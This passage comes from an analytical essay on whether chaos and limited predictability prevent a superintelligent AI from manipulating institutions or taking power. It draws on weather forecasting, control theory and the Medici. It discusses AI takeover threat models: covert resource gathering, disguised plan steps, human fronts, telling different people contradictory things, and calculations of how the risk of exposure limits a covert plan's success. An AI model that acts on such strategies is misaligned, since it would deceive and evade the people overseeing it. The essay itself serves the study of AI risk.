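Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train a long-range planner. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps, and that each step carries a probability p of a mistake that ruins everything. The chance of ever reaching the reward is then

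(1 − p)^H

If a system has a 5% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time but a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so it has almost no successes to learn from on the longer task. A company also can't go back a year and try a different decision, the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move.

They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. A system trained this way would acquire a long-term goal only if the goal helped with the short-term objective. GPT-3, an early language model, could have scored well over a long passage by writing "blah" until each further "blah" became easy to predict. It didn't, because its training rewarded each word separately. They also didn't expect deployed systems to learn much on the job. They estimated that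 a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while an AI might train on a trillion. They equated the trillion tokens to 5 million years of work, though their figures give 500,000.

Part of the argument, the 2022 claim that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, is now out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model it had trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and programming. A better starting model also eases the difficulty. By the formula, if the risk of a ruinous mistake falls from 5% to 0.5% a step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. A system ten times as reliable can attempt tasks about ten times as long, a far larger gain than in chaotic systems, where ten times the precision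 adds only a fixed amount to the prediction horizon.

But tasks that a program can score are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, and a ten-year strategy can't be scored quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that learning from the real world will remain slow wherever mistakes are costly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. So the premise about reinforcement learning has failed, but the premise that long-term strategies provide little feedback still looks sound.

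### Chaos inside a single listener

Chaos may limit a manipulator's forecasts of one person as well as its forecasts of institutions. In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson review the evidence for this and look for a way the random motion of atoms could grow until it changes what someone does. That growth would need chaos at every scale in between. If the brain were orderly at even one scale, averages at that scale would be predictable and would keep smaller-scale noise from affecting behaviour. A computer's bits block noise in the same way, by staying at either 0 or 1.

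Studies of the nervous system have found both chaos and order at almost every scale. A single nerve cell can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically, although some of the experiments used electrical or chemical conditions unlike those in a living animal. In one small network of cells from a guinea pig's brain, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The retina responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second and chaotically to more than 15 flashes a second. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal encounters a smell it has learned.

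The evidence for the whole brain is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or only noise. Chaos is clear in epileptic seizures, where uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a Lyapunov time of about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. So for the whole brain, the claim that prediction errors multiply within a second relies on data from brains that are not working normally.

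AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second, in whatever respects the brain is chaotic. This treats the Lyapunov time, which measures how fast small errors grow, as the limit on how long prediction is possible. If errors began at one part in a billion and doubled every 0.4 seconds, they would take 30 doublings, or 12 seconds, to ruin the forecast. The longer horizon matters little in practice, because most conversations last longer than 12 seconds.

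On this view, a system could not manipulate someone by simulating their brain exactly, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. AI Impacts also thinks that chaos makes it less likely that some strange image or sentence could reliably trigger a chosen response. The best forecasts of a person may come from empathy, which uses our own brain as a rough model of theirs, much as climate records give the best long-range forecasts of the weather. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the limit on persuasion is fairly low. They suggested comparing this limit with the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not done so.

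AI Impacts qualifies the argument heavily. Some human behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or because the chaos has stable averages. A persuader could also run an imperfect copy of a person many times and choose the message that worked most often, which requires only an estimate of each message's probability of working. AI Impacts accepts that this might be possible, but notes that the probabilities could themselves shift chaotically, and makes no strong claim either way. It also thinks that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos, and that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It therefore rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that humans with narrow AI tools could effectively compete with a superintelligent system.

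Heninger and Johnson also observe that anyone who designs or plans something tends to avoid chaos, because plans work better where the world is orderly. This helps the manipulator, because a capable planner would build its plan from the most regular parts of human life, such as a firm that fills routine orders, rather than from a single remark.

The evidence on whether societies are chaotic is limited, and AI Impacts says it has little expertise on the question. Its clearest example is traffic flow, which can vary chaotically. It is sceptical of studies that report chaos in financial markets. Markets would be hard to predict even without chaos, because anyone who spots a pattern in prices can make money from it until it disappears.

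### A ceiling close to human performance

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on chaos. They argue that some tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning prediction error that no further data or better model could remove, and that humans are already close to the limit in these tasks. They therefore predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

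They admit that the wording leaves some room for argument about how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Many tests of AI persuasion ask only whether people believe a claim, and one had them give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Results like these can't refute the prediction because of its condition about self-interest. But the condition also limits what the prediction can reassure us about, since many people who help a manipulator would believe they were acting in their own interest, like the person who is paid to mix the proteins, or Alice, who wants the technology.

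*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) points out that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't show that humans are near it. The essay cites Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which the superforecasters, the participants with the most accurate records, were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Most of the superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects. If differences in skill among humans can triple how far ahead people can forecast with a given accuracy, forecasts don't all fail at the same point. The superforecasters might still be at the limit, though, and we can't tell from their record whether they are.

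People can also forecast poorly for reasons other than irreducible error. The psychologist James Shanteau found that experts become good at their work where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting, but often do not where it is rare, as in intelligence analysis. An AI that could practise on thousands of past cases might improve where human analysts never had the chance. However, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think that long-range political forecasting is itself impossible. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

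### Whether nature fixes the horizon

Writers on both sides use the weather as the standard example of a prediction limit that no intelligence can extend, and most put that limit at around two weeks. The figure has never been exact, and experiments with physics-based models have given limits of 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. In 2025 two atmospheric scientists challenged the two-week figure more directly.

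In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a weather model trained on decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with what actually happened. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first over two days and then over longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and never by less than 77%. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

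Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the right starting state, but a real forecaster doesn't have that information. They say that nobody yet knows how to find such a state in time for a forecast. They claim only that one exists, and argue that errors in small features such as clouds may affect the large-scale weather less than the conventional view assumes.

There is evidence against even this weaker claim. The adjusted starting states reduced the four-day forecast error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model. A true correction to the record of the atmosphere should have helped both models by similar amounts. Evidently, much of the adjustment was compensating for faults in GraphCast.

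Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this by adjusting the model instead of the starting state. Changing about 90,000 of the model's numbers, roughly 0.25% of the total, cut the error at ten days by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state. So a good fit to past weather doesn't show that better measurement was what the forecast needed. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, and that they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (matching the accidents of one particular case) begins. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, likewise say that predictability beyond two weeks can arise "within AI models", and add that calculations of this kind do not remove the limits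 that chaos imposes.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of the smallest errors that Lorenz described, and traces this to training data that leave out small, fast features. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that steps forward 1 hour at a time, which learned from finer detail in time, behaves more like the real atmosphere but gives skilful forecasts for only 2 days. Some of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, an AI trained on every detail predicted the large-scale pattern about seven times worse than one trained on only the large scales.

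The two-week limit for detailed forecasts therefore still holds, at least for anyone who doesn't already know the outcome. But the result of Hassanzadeh and colleagues weakens the inference from chaotic neurons to unpredictable people. A forecaster who ignores fine detail can sometimes predict further ahead than one who includes it, because the model learns the average effect of the detail without picking up the errors in it. An AI forecasting how a ministry would respond to a proposal would not have to simulate the officials' brains. However, it would learn only the broad pattern, and the story of the single remark depends on the sort of detail that such a model leaves out.

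Confident claims that a kind of forecasting is impossible have been wrong before. One earlier estimate held that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's models do it with about 40 years, partly because they use better learning methods than the estimate assumed and partly because they can apply what they learn in one region to another. But those 40 years of data describe the whole atmosphere every few hours, under physical laws that stayed the same. Nobody has a comparable record of a government, and a government's rules and staff change while the forecaster is collecting data.

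## The reply that an adaptive strategy needs no long-range forecast

Someone who gives this reply can accept that nobody will ever forecast a government's behaviour far ahead. But they reject a premise that AI Impacts uses to explain why chaos matters to the debate, which is that high skill at many tasks requires predicting what would follow from each possible choice. They think an agent who sees the result of each choice before making the next needs mostly short-range predictions, even to reach a distant goal.

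### Knowing the destination but not the route

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, from the Sequences, begins with an amateur watching Garry Kasparov play chess against a lesser grandmaster. The amateur can guess the next move only by looking for the best one, so the guess would be the same whichever player was making the move. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore lets the amateur predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, but it doesn't help predict Kasparov's moves.

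Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, even before you get into the car and without knowing where in the city you are starting. Your forecast depends on your friend wanting you to catch the flight, knowing the city, and planning well enough to get you there. It doesn't work forward from the present one step at a time, as most forecasts do, so it avoids the problem of an early error that makes the later steps wrong.

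This explains how an outcome can be predictable when the route to it isn't, but it doesn't show that an AI would succeed in taking power. We expect the driver to arrive because drivers reach airports every day, and we expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten other grandmasters. No AI has a comparable record of taking over countries. The driver also has no opponent, and Kasparov's opponent can resist only on a board that both players can see, under rules that neither can change.

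Research on Go supports the narrower point that a player can win without being especially good at predicting the opponent. In 2017 DeepMind compared a program that had learned from records of human games with one that had learned only by playing against itself. The self-taught program was worse at predicting the moves of human professionals, but it beat the other program. A strong move in Go is strong against any reply. Some actions in human affairs, such as copying a file, also work however other people respond, but the success of a request for a favour depends on one person's response.

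### Catching the ball

Heninger's essay on pinball shows how quickly a bouncing ball becomes unpredictable, but it also describes how experts play. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, avoiding the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as support for his argument, since the experts succeed only where the ball is predictable. His critics on LessWrong think it refutes his claim that you can't plan a consistently good strategy if you can't predict what will happen. One of them says professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until tiredness stops them.

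The critics are right that a pinball player doesn't need a long-range forecast. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so the player starts the next shot with the ball under control. A horizon of 12 bounces would matter only if the ball had to bounce more than 12 times between catches, and an expert prevents that. One critic adds that anyone who badly needed a high score would not play by the rules. They could move the ball with a magnet, open the back of the machine or pay an expert to play for them, and chaos would not prevent any of these.

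For societies, the reply depends on there being events after which most earlier details stop mattering, and some events do work this way. Once a bank has paid out a loan, the loan officer's mood that morning makes little difference to the borrower. A signed contract, an appointment to a job and a working copy of a program are similar, and institutions create many of them deliberately so that people can rely on one another. A manipulator could plan from one such point to the next and ignore most of what happens in between. But the manipulator doesn't control whether these outcomes last. A court can cancel the contract, and an employer can dismiss the new recruit.

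### Whether the chaos argument proves too much

Critics also object that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning. The argument is that plans require prediction, chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and a superintelligence therefore can't plan far ahead. None of this depends on the planner being a machine, so it applies equally to people. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica, so the conclusion is false of people and the argument must contain a mistake.

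This reply refutes the claim that chaos makes long-range achievement impossible. It is weaker against Barak and Edelman, and against AI Impacts, who claim only that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains. They can say that humans already exploit most of the regularity in the world and that the rest is mostly noise. The critics answer that nobody has shown this, and that any argument for it would also have to allow for the progress people still expect to make. They are right that there is no principled reason to assume little regularity is left, but the same is true of assuming that a lot is left, at least of the kind that would help someone manipulate an institution.

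The human examples also come from projects with wide support. The Moon program had a public budget, hundreds of thousands of willing helpers and permission to fail publicly. It shows that feedback can help a project get through years of surprises when most of the people involved want it to succeed. An AI system seeking power would have to manage without that support or obtain it by deceit.

A commenter who defended Heninger argued that skill can't make up for every shortage of information, equipment or access. In Go, for example, even a perfect player limited to placing stones on the board would lose to an average human who started with a large enough advantage in stones. Another commenter agreed in principle but replied that companies are giving AI systems as many such advantages as they can.

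### Long aims from short plans

If elaborate long-range plans don't work, a very capable system would presumably notice and not rely on them. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that such a system would use simple, short plans in the fields where it had the greatest advantage, such as breaking into computers. Another argued that if you asked a system for a plan to solve a problem, a good plan wouldn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

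Barak partly accepts this reply in his own comments on the essay. He expects that an AI able to act alone for long periods will be made of pieces that each make visible short-term progress. A self-driving car, for example, will eventually cross from New York to Los Angeles by breaking the trip into many small journeys. So he accepts that a series of short tasks can achieve a long-range aim. But he denies that this gives the AI much advantage over people, who can follow the same series and check each piece because its purpose is clear.

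A commenter who disagreed worried that training could teach such a system to disguise its steps. This may happen if developers penalise individual steps that look bad but keep rewarding overall success. The plan would still consist of short steps, but they would no longer reveal its purpose.

Another dispute is about how much each side can observe. One reader, using Jeff Bezos as an example of a chief executive, estimated that he could read about 1,000 pages of reports in a day. An AI running Amazon could take in the raw record of what every customer did on the site, which the reader put at roughly 30 million times as much information. This advantage doesn't depend on long forecasts, because it comes from seeing more of the present. Barak and Edelman would give the human executive AI tools to do the same analysis. The reader objected that the executive would then either work from a summary,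 losing most of the detail, or approve whatever the tools recommended, in which case the tools would be running the firm.

Economists have studied how far short forecasts can replace long ones. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, imagine someone who has to keep adjusting an activity, such as a firm's output, to changing conditions. In each period the decision-maker chooses a level X and suffers a loss of

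½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

where θ is the level that turns out to have been best and α measures how costly it is to adjust. Because the cost depends on the square of the change, one change of 10 units costs 50α, while ten changes of 1 unit cost only 5α in total. A long-range forecast is useful because it lets the decision-maker start a gradual change early.

If there are no adjustment costs, short forecasts are a perfect substitute for long ones. Millner and Heyen also found that short-run predictability can be much more important than long-run predictability even when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large. In a summary of the research, the American Economic Association gives the opposite case of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it later, and so needs to know the weather months ahead.

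This model is the best formal support for the reply, but it covers an easier problem than manipulation. In the model, the decision-maker's actions don't change the conditions. The decision-maker always finds out afterwards what the best choice would have been, and can recover from any mistake by adjusting, at a penalty. A manipulator deals with people who react, may never learn why one of them refused, and may not be able to recover if someone discovers the manipulation.

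### Kosoy, Barak and growth that does not settle

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay that they had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the possible states are confined to a limited range. Even if a forecaster starts with a fairly good idea of the state, the forecasts become less informative over time until the best one available is a stationary distribution, a fixed spread of probabilities that doesn't depend on where the system started. For the weather, this is roughly what the local climate records show.

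Kosoy argued that wealth and technology are different because they have no upper limit on any time scale that matters to us. Economic output and technical knowledge have long been growing without settling into a fixed range. Physics must impose a limit eventually, but humanity is far from it. This leaves a lot of room for an AI to plan further ahead than people can.

A lasting advantage in growth tends to outweigh luck over time. Suppose one firm tends to grow 5 percentage points a year faster than another, and luck shifts the difference by 20 points either way in a typical year. After t years, the expected lead is 5t points, but luck has typically shifted it by only about 20√t points, because independent good and bad years partly cancel out. If the firms start out equal, the faster one has a 60% chance of being ahead after one year, 84% after 16 years and 98% after 64. It therefore becomes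 easier over time to predict which firm will be larger, even though the size of each becomes harder to predict.

Barak answered that a forecaster can separate the trend from the chaos. The trend never stabilizes, but a simple rule describes it about as well as anything can, and the chaotic part is noise in the long run. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long periods the simple rule provides most of the accuracy that anyone can achieve.

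Mathematicians have proved theorems of this kind about functions of many yes-or-no inputs. Suppose that 101 people vote by tossing coins, and a clerk has a 1% chance of misreading each ballot. The misreadings change which side has the majority only about 5% of the time, but they change whether the number of yes votes is odd or even more than 40% of the time, because a single misreading is enough. A strategy that depends on getting every detail right is sensitive to small errors in the same way.

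Kosoy was not persuaded and thought Barak's claim needed to be stated more rigorously. She pointed out that social and physical processes run at many speeds, and that the state a fast process settles into is an input to slower ones. A planner could therefore start from the slow processes and work back to what the fast ones must do. She compared a large gap in talent here to one in any other contest, where circumstances matter but a big enough gap still produces lopsided outcomes.

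Barak's answer works well as a claim about forecasting. In the example of the two firms, anyone can predict that the faster grower will probably end up ahead, and a brilliant forecaster would add little. But Kosoy's point also concerns action, and the example assumes the extra 5 points of growth. In a real firm, that growth would come from thousands of decisions about products, prices and staff, with results that appear within weeks or months. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to be very good at such decisions. If it is, an AI could gain a long-range advantage without making any good long-range forecasts. Neither of them settled whether humans with the same tools would grow just as fast.

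### What is useful in most futures

An AI can accumulate money, allies and information without aiming at any particular future, because they help with a very wide range of goals. Money can buy whatever turns out to be needed. Allies can act in places that nobody expected to matter, and information improves the next decision, whatever it is about. All three also make it easier to recover from mistakes and try again. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims.

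Unpredictability can strengthen the case for gathering such resources and the general-purpose power they provide. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures and you can prepare for only one. If you prepare for the right one you gain 100, and otherwise nothing, so your average gain is 10. If saving money would be worth 30 in every future, saving is the better choice. Preparing for a particular future would be better only if you had more than a 30% chance of picking the right one.

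A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay made this argument against it. An AI that knew how hard it was to predict the future might not commit to any plan for taking over. It would gather resources as firms and politicians do, so it would not necessarily alarm anyone. It might then find one day that it had enough power to act against people, even if its planning until then had been no better than a human's.

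Barak and Edelman responded by asking why an AI would be more likely to succeed at this than ambitious people with equally good short-term AI tools. Many people already want money and allies for their own ends, and rivals, laws and the threat of retaliation restrain most of them. The same defences might restrain an AI, provided it was not much more capable than its opponents. The dispute is then about whether the two sides would be evenly matched rather than about chaos. They might not be if, for example, the defenders' tools shared the attacker's goals, a possibility another commenter raised.

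Resources also bring problems that the calculation leaves out. Other people want the same money and allies. Allies change their minds, and information goes out of date. A bank account or a data centre has to be in somebody's name, so an AI that wanted to hold one secretly would need a person or a company as a front.

### Cosimo de' Medici and other improvisers

The best-documented human case is from fifteenth-century Florence, where the banker Cosimo de' Medici took control of the republic in 1434 and founded a dynasty that dominated the city for three centuries. Machiavelli, writing almost a hundred years later, attributed nearly everything good or bad in the city's recent history to Cosimo's deep and ruthless scheming. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) argue that Machiavelli inferred Cosimo's intentions from the outcome, and that Cosimo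 had no grand design to take over the state.

They used historians' records of elite families to map nine kinds of tie among them, including marriages, business partnerships, loans and patronage. The Medici connected groups that otherwise had little to do with one another. Much of this network had formed around Cosimo because of a failed workers' revolt in 1378–82 and the way the leading families then married among themselves. Wars between 1424 and 1433 brought a financial crisis, and Cosimo suddenly grasped what his network could do politically only during the war with Milan.

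Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's style "robust action". He kept his options open for futures he could not foresee, while drawing his opponents into commitments that made them predictable. He served only three two-month terms in the republic's highest office and hardly ever gave a public speech. He usually answered passionate requests by saying little more than that he would look into them. Each group could interpret his actions in its own way, and others often guessed what he wanted and provided it.

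Cosimo gained control of a state through a long series of reactions that he had not planned. This is strong evidence that such a rise doesn't require a long-range forecast, but weaker evidence that anyone could bring one about on purpose. Padgett and Ansell warn that "robust action will not work for just anyone", because it depends on having the right network, and Cosimo did not design his. He also avoided committing himself to specific goals, whereas the AI in the any-channel argument is supposed to have a particular goal, even if it is flexible about how to reach it.

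Scientia's research profile *Professor John F. Padgett* adds that because Cosimo was the only link between some of these circles, he could tell them contradictory things with little risk of discovery. An AI that talks separately to millions of people is in a similar position in that most of them never compare what it tells them. But a company that keeps records of the conversations can compare them all, whereas nobody in Florence could compare everything Cosimo said.

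The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a more ordinary kind of improvisation in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials don't, and can't, list every possible policy and work out all its consequences. They compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and correct it when problems appear. Because the steps are small, officials don't need predictions that no one could make, and they can fix most errors quickly. Lindblom later added that a rapid series of small changes can transform a society faster than an occasional large reform. But his officials work in public and get much of their feedback from complaints by groups whose interests they overlooked. A manipulator who works in secret loses much of that feedback.

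Cases like Cosimo's also have a selection problem. If 1,000 ambitious people improvise and 1% of them succeed by luck, historians will have ten impressive careers to study, and each will look like evidence that improvising works. The other 990 leave few records. Padgett and Ansell compare the Medici with their main opponents, but that is only one contest in one city. To learn how often adaptive strategies succeed, someone would have to pick a group of improvisers before knowing how they turned out and follow all of them, including those who were caught.

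### Retries and exposure

Feedback can make a long plan much more likely to succeed, even if the planner gets no better at forecasting. Suppose a plan has 20 necessary steps, each with a 90% chance of working. A fixed plan succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose the planner can see when a step has failed and try it once more, with the same chance of success. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

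But each attempt might also reveal the plan to someone who can stop it. Let e be the chance that an attempt leads to ruinous exposure, and p the chance that an attempt works if it doesn't. With one retry, the planner completes a step with probability

(1 − e)p + (1 − e)²(1 − p)p

The first term covers success at the first attempt, and the second covers an unexposed failure followed by success. With p at 90% and e at 2%, the terms add up to 96.8%, so the 20-step plan succeeds 53% of the time. Raising e to 10% lowers the plan's success rate to 8%.

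| Chance of ruinous exposure per attempt | No retries | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 82% | 100% |
| 2% | 8% | 53% | 64% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 8% | 10% |

Unlimited retries guarantee success when there is no risk of exposure, but with a 10% risk they achieve less than a fixed plan would with no risk. So for a covert plan of this length, the chance of being caught can matter more than the ability to try again.

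These calculations assume that the planner always knows whether a step has worked, that a failed attempt changes nothing else, and that the risks stay the same. They also assume that a second attempt is independent of the first. This is often false, because an official who turns down a request may warn colleagues, or may have been following a rule that those colleagues also follow. If the retry works only 45% of the time, the plan succeeds 32% of the time even with no risk of exposure, compared with 82% if retries are independent.

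The planner would also do better if it learned from its failures, found a way around a blocked step, or made its early attempts where exposure would do little harm. The length of the plan makes the largest difference. With one retry per step and a 10% risk of exposure per attempt, a three-step plan succeeds 69% of the time. Yudkowsky's DNA order has about that many human steps, whereas the story of the single remark has an unknown but much larger number and allows no retries.

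## What control theory requires of anyone steering an unstable system

Control theory is the mathematics engineers use to keep aircraft, reactors and other machines on course. It describes exactly how feedback can replace a long forecast and what doing so requires.

In an unstable system, small departures from the intended path grow unless someone corrects them. Suppose a departure starts at 0.001 and doubles at every step, and the operator can tolerate nothing larger than 1. Without correction, the departure reaches 1.024 after ten steps. If the operator instead measures the state every third step and pushes it back to within 0.001 of the path, the departure doubles only three times between corrections, so it never exceeds 0.008, however many steps there are.

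The prediction horizon is still about ten steps, as the formula for chaotic systems would give, but it now limits the time between corrections rather than the length of the journey. The operator can never stop correcting, and a journey of a million steps takes about 333,000 corrections. Missing one lets the departure reach 0.064, and missing three in a row lets it pass 1. The measurements must also be accurate enough. If they are accurate only to 0.2, the departure passes 1 before the next correction.

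### Holding a chaotic system still, and aiming it

In this example, the operator can push as hard as necessary, but physicists have shown that very small pushes can be enough, even in a chaotic system. The best-known method is from *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990). A chaotic system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat forever if it landed exactly on one. The operator picks a useful cycle, waits until the system comes near it, and changes one setting slightly so that the next step brings the system back towards the cycle.

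Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with a rule that turns each value x into the next:

next x = r x(1 − x)

When the setting r is 3.8, the values vary chaotically between 0 and 1. A value of about 0.7368 repeats at every step, but any small departure d from it is multiplied by about −1.8 at each step. Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next value by about 0.194Δr, so the operator can cancel the departure by choosing Δr = 1.8d/0.194, or about 9.3d. If x is 0.001 too high, raising r from 3.8 to 3.8093 for one step leaves an error of less than 0.00001, compared with 0.0018 if the operator does nothing.

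An operator who may change r only slightly has to wait until x happens to come very close to the target, and halving the largest permitted change doubles the average wait. Random disturbances sometimes knock the system away from the target, and the operator must then wait for it to return. Ott and colleagues say that the method is useless if this happens often.

The operator doesn't need to know the system's equations, because a long record of measurements is enough to work out the cycles and how they respond to a push. Ott and colleagues call chaos a great advantage because small pushes let the operator choose among many cycles and switch between them, whereas in a system with one steady cycle they produce only small changes. But a chaotic system already passes near all of the cycles the operator can choose, so the method can't make it do something entirely new.

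A related technique, called targeting, shortens the wait. If the effect of a push doubles at each step, a push of 0.001 moves the system by about 1 after ten steps. Pushes of slightly different sizes therefore lead to very different places, and the operator can calculate which one leads to the target. Troy Shinbrot and colleagues described the technique in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) and found that it still worked with a little noise or small errors in the model. In *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), targeting took about 10 units of time to reach a state the system would typically have taken 10 billion units to reach by itself. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended it to a mechanical system with four variables and two unstable directions, and reached the target in 35 steps on average instead of roughly 100 billion.

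Using a chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes to steer it also works outside computer models. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first laboratory demonstration. NASA had already used the same sensitivity to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel (*Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon*, 2000).

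Targeting is the closest thing in physics to the story of the single remark, because the operator chooses a tiny push for its effect many steps later. But the operator has to calculate where each push leads, and can do so only within the prediction horizon. NASA could do this because the equations of gravity are known and a spacecraft's position can be measured precisely. Someone who chose a remark this way could count on its effects only for as many reactions as they could forecast.

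### How far ahead a controller still has to look

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested how small a controller's pushes and how short its forecasts can be when its observations are imperfect. They used a three-variable model of moving air that Lorenz published in 1963. A plot of the model's path looks like the two wings of a butterfly. The system circles one wing and crosses to the other at irregular times, and the controller's aim was to keep it on one wing.

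One run of the model stood in for the real weather. The control program received only noisy measurements of that run, one set every 8 steps (a circuit of a wing takes about 75). After each set, the program made three slightly different forecasts. If any of them crossed to the other wing, the program chose the direction of a small push from the difference between that forecast and one that stayed. It applied such a push at each of the seven steps before the next measurements.

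Miyoshi and Sun ran each version 40 times, for 8,000 steps per run, or more than 100 circuits. When the program looked four circuits ahead, pushes of size 0.05 kept the system on its wing in 39 of the 40 runs, although the typical measurement error was 28 times as large as the push. Pushes of 0.02 were too weak and succeeded in only two runs. Larger pushes weren't necessarily better, and those of 0.5 succeeded in 21 runs. Pushes in random directions were ineffective. With pushes of 0.05, the program succeeded in all 40 runs even when it had measurements of only one of the three variables.

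The result about forecasts is less helpful to the reply from feedback. The program rarely succeeded when it looked less than about 2.5 circuits, or 188 steps, ahead. Miyoshi and Sun suggest that this is because a crossing takes about 2.3 circuits to develop. Although the program could correct course every 8 steps, it needed forecasts more than 20 times that long. The earlier claim that a manipulator need forecast only as far as its next chance to correct course is therefore true only if it can push hard. A small push takes time to grow, so anyone limited to small pushes has to foresee trouble well in advance.

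The forecasts also have to include both good and bad outcomes. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that Miyoshi and Sun's method worked only when the experimenter artificially widened the spread of the forecasts, probably because the method needs an example of each outcome to compare. A manipulator using it would need to imagine both how a plan might fail and how the same situation might turn out well.

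Researchers have gone somewhat further in other simulations. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger, partly observed model. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), pushes no larger than 0.055 kept a Lorenz system out of an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080, so a controller can sometimes be weaker than the noise. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) used a type of neural network to return an eight-variable system close to its usual behaviour after the force driving it changed.

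### How much an operator has to observe

Any controller, however clever, also needs a minimum amount of information. Suppose the operator knows only that the state lies in a range of width W. If errors double at each step, the range is 2W wide one step later. Pushing the system shifts the range but doesn't narrow it. The answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the state is in the upper half, cuts the range back to W. Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, so a system whose error doubles each step needs at least one bit of observation per step to keep the uncertainty from growing without limit.

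Engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem. If errors grow by a factor a at each step, the operator needs at least log₂ a bits per step on average. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains in its review of earlier work that these requirements add up when several quantities are unstable. Ten quantities that each double at every step therefore need at least ten bits per step.

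Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out what happens when there is noise as well. In their system the next state is

aX + Z − U

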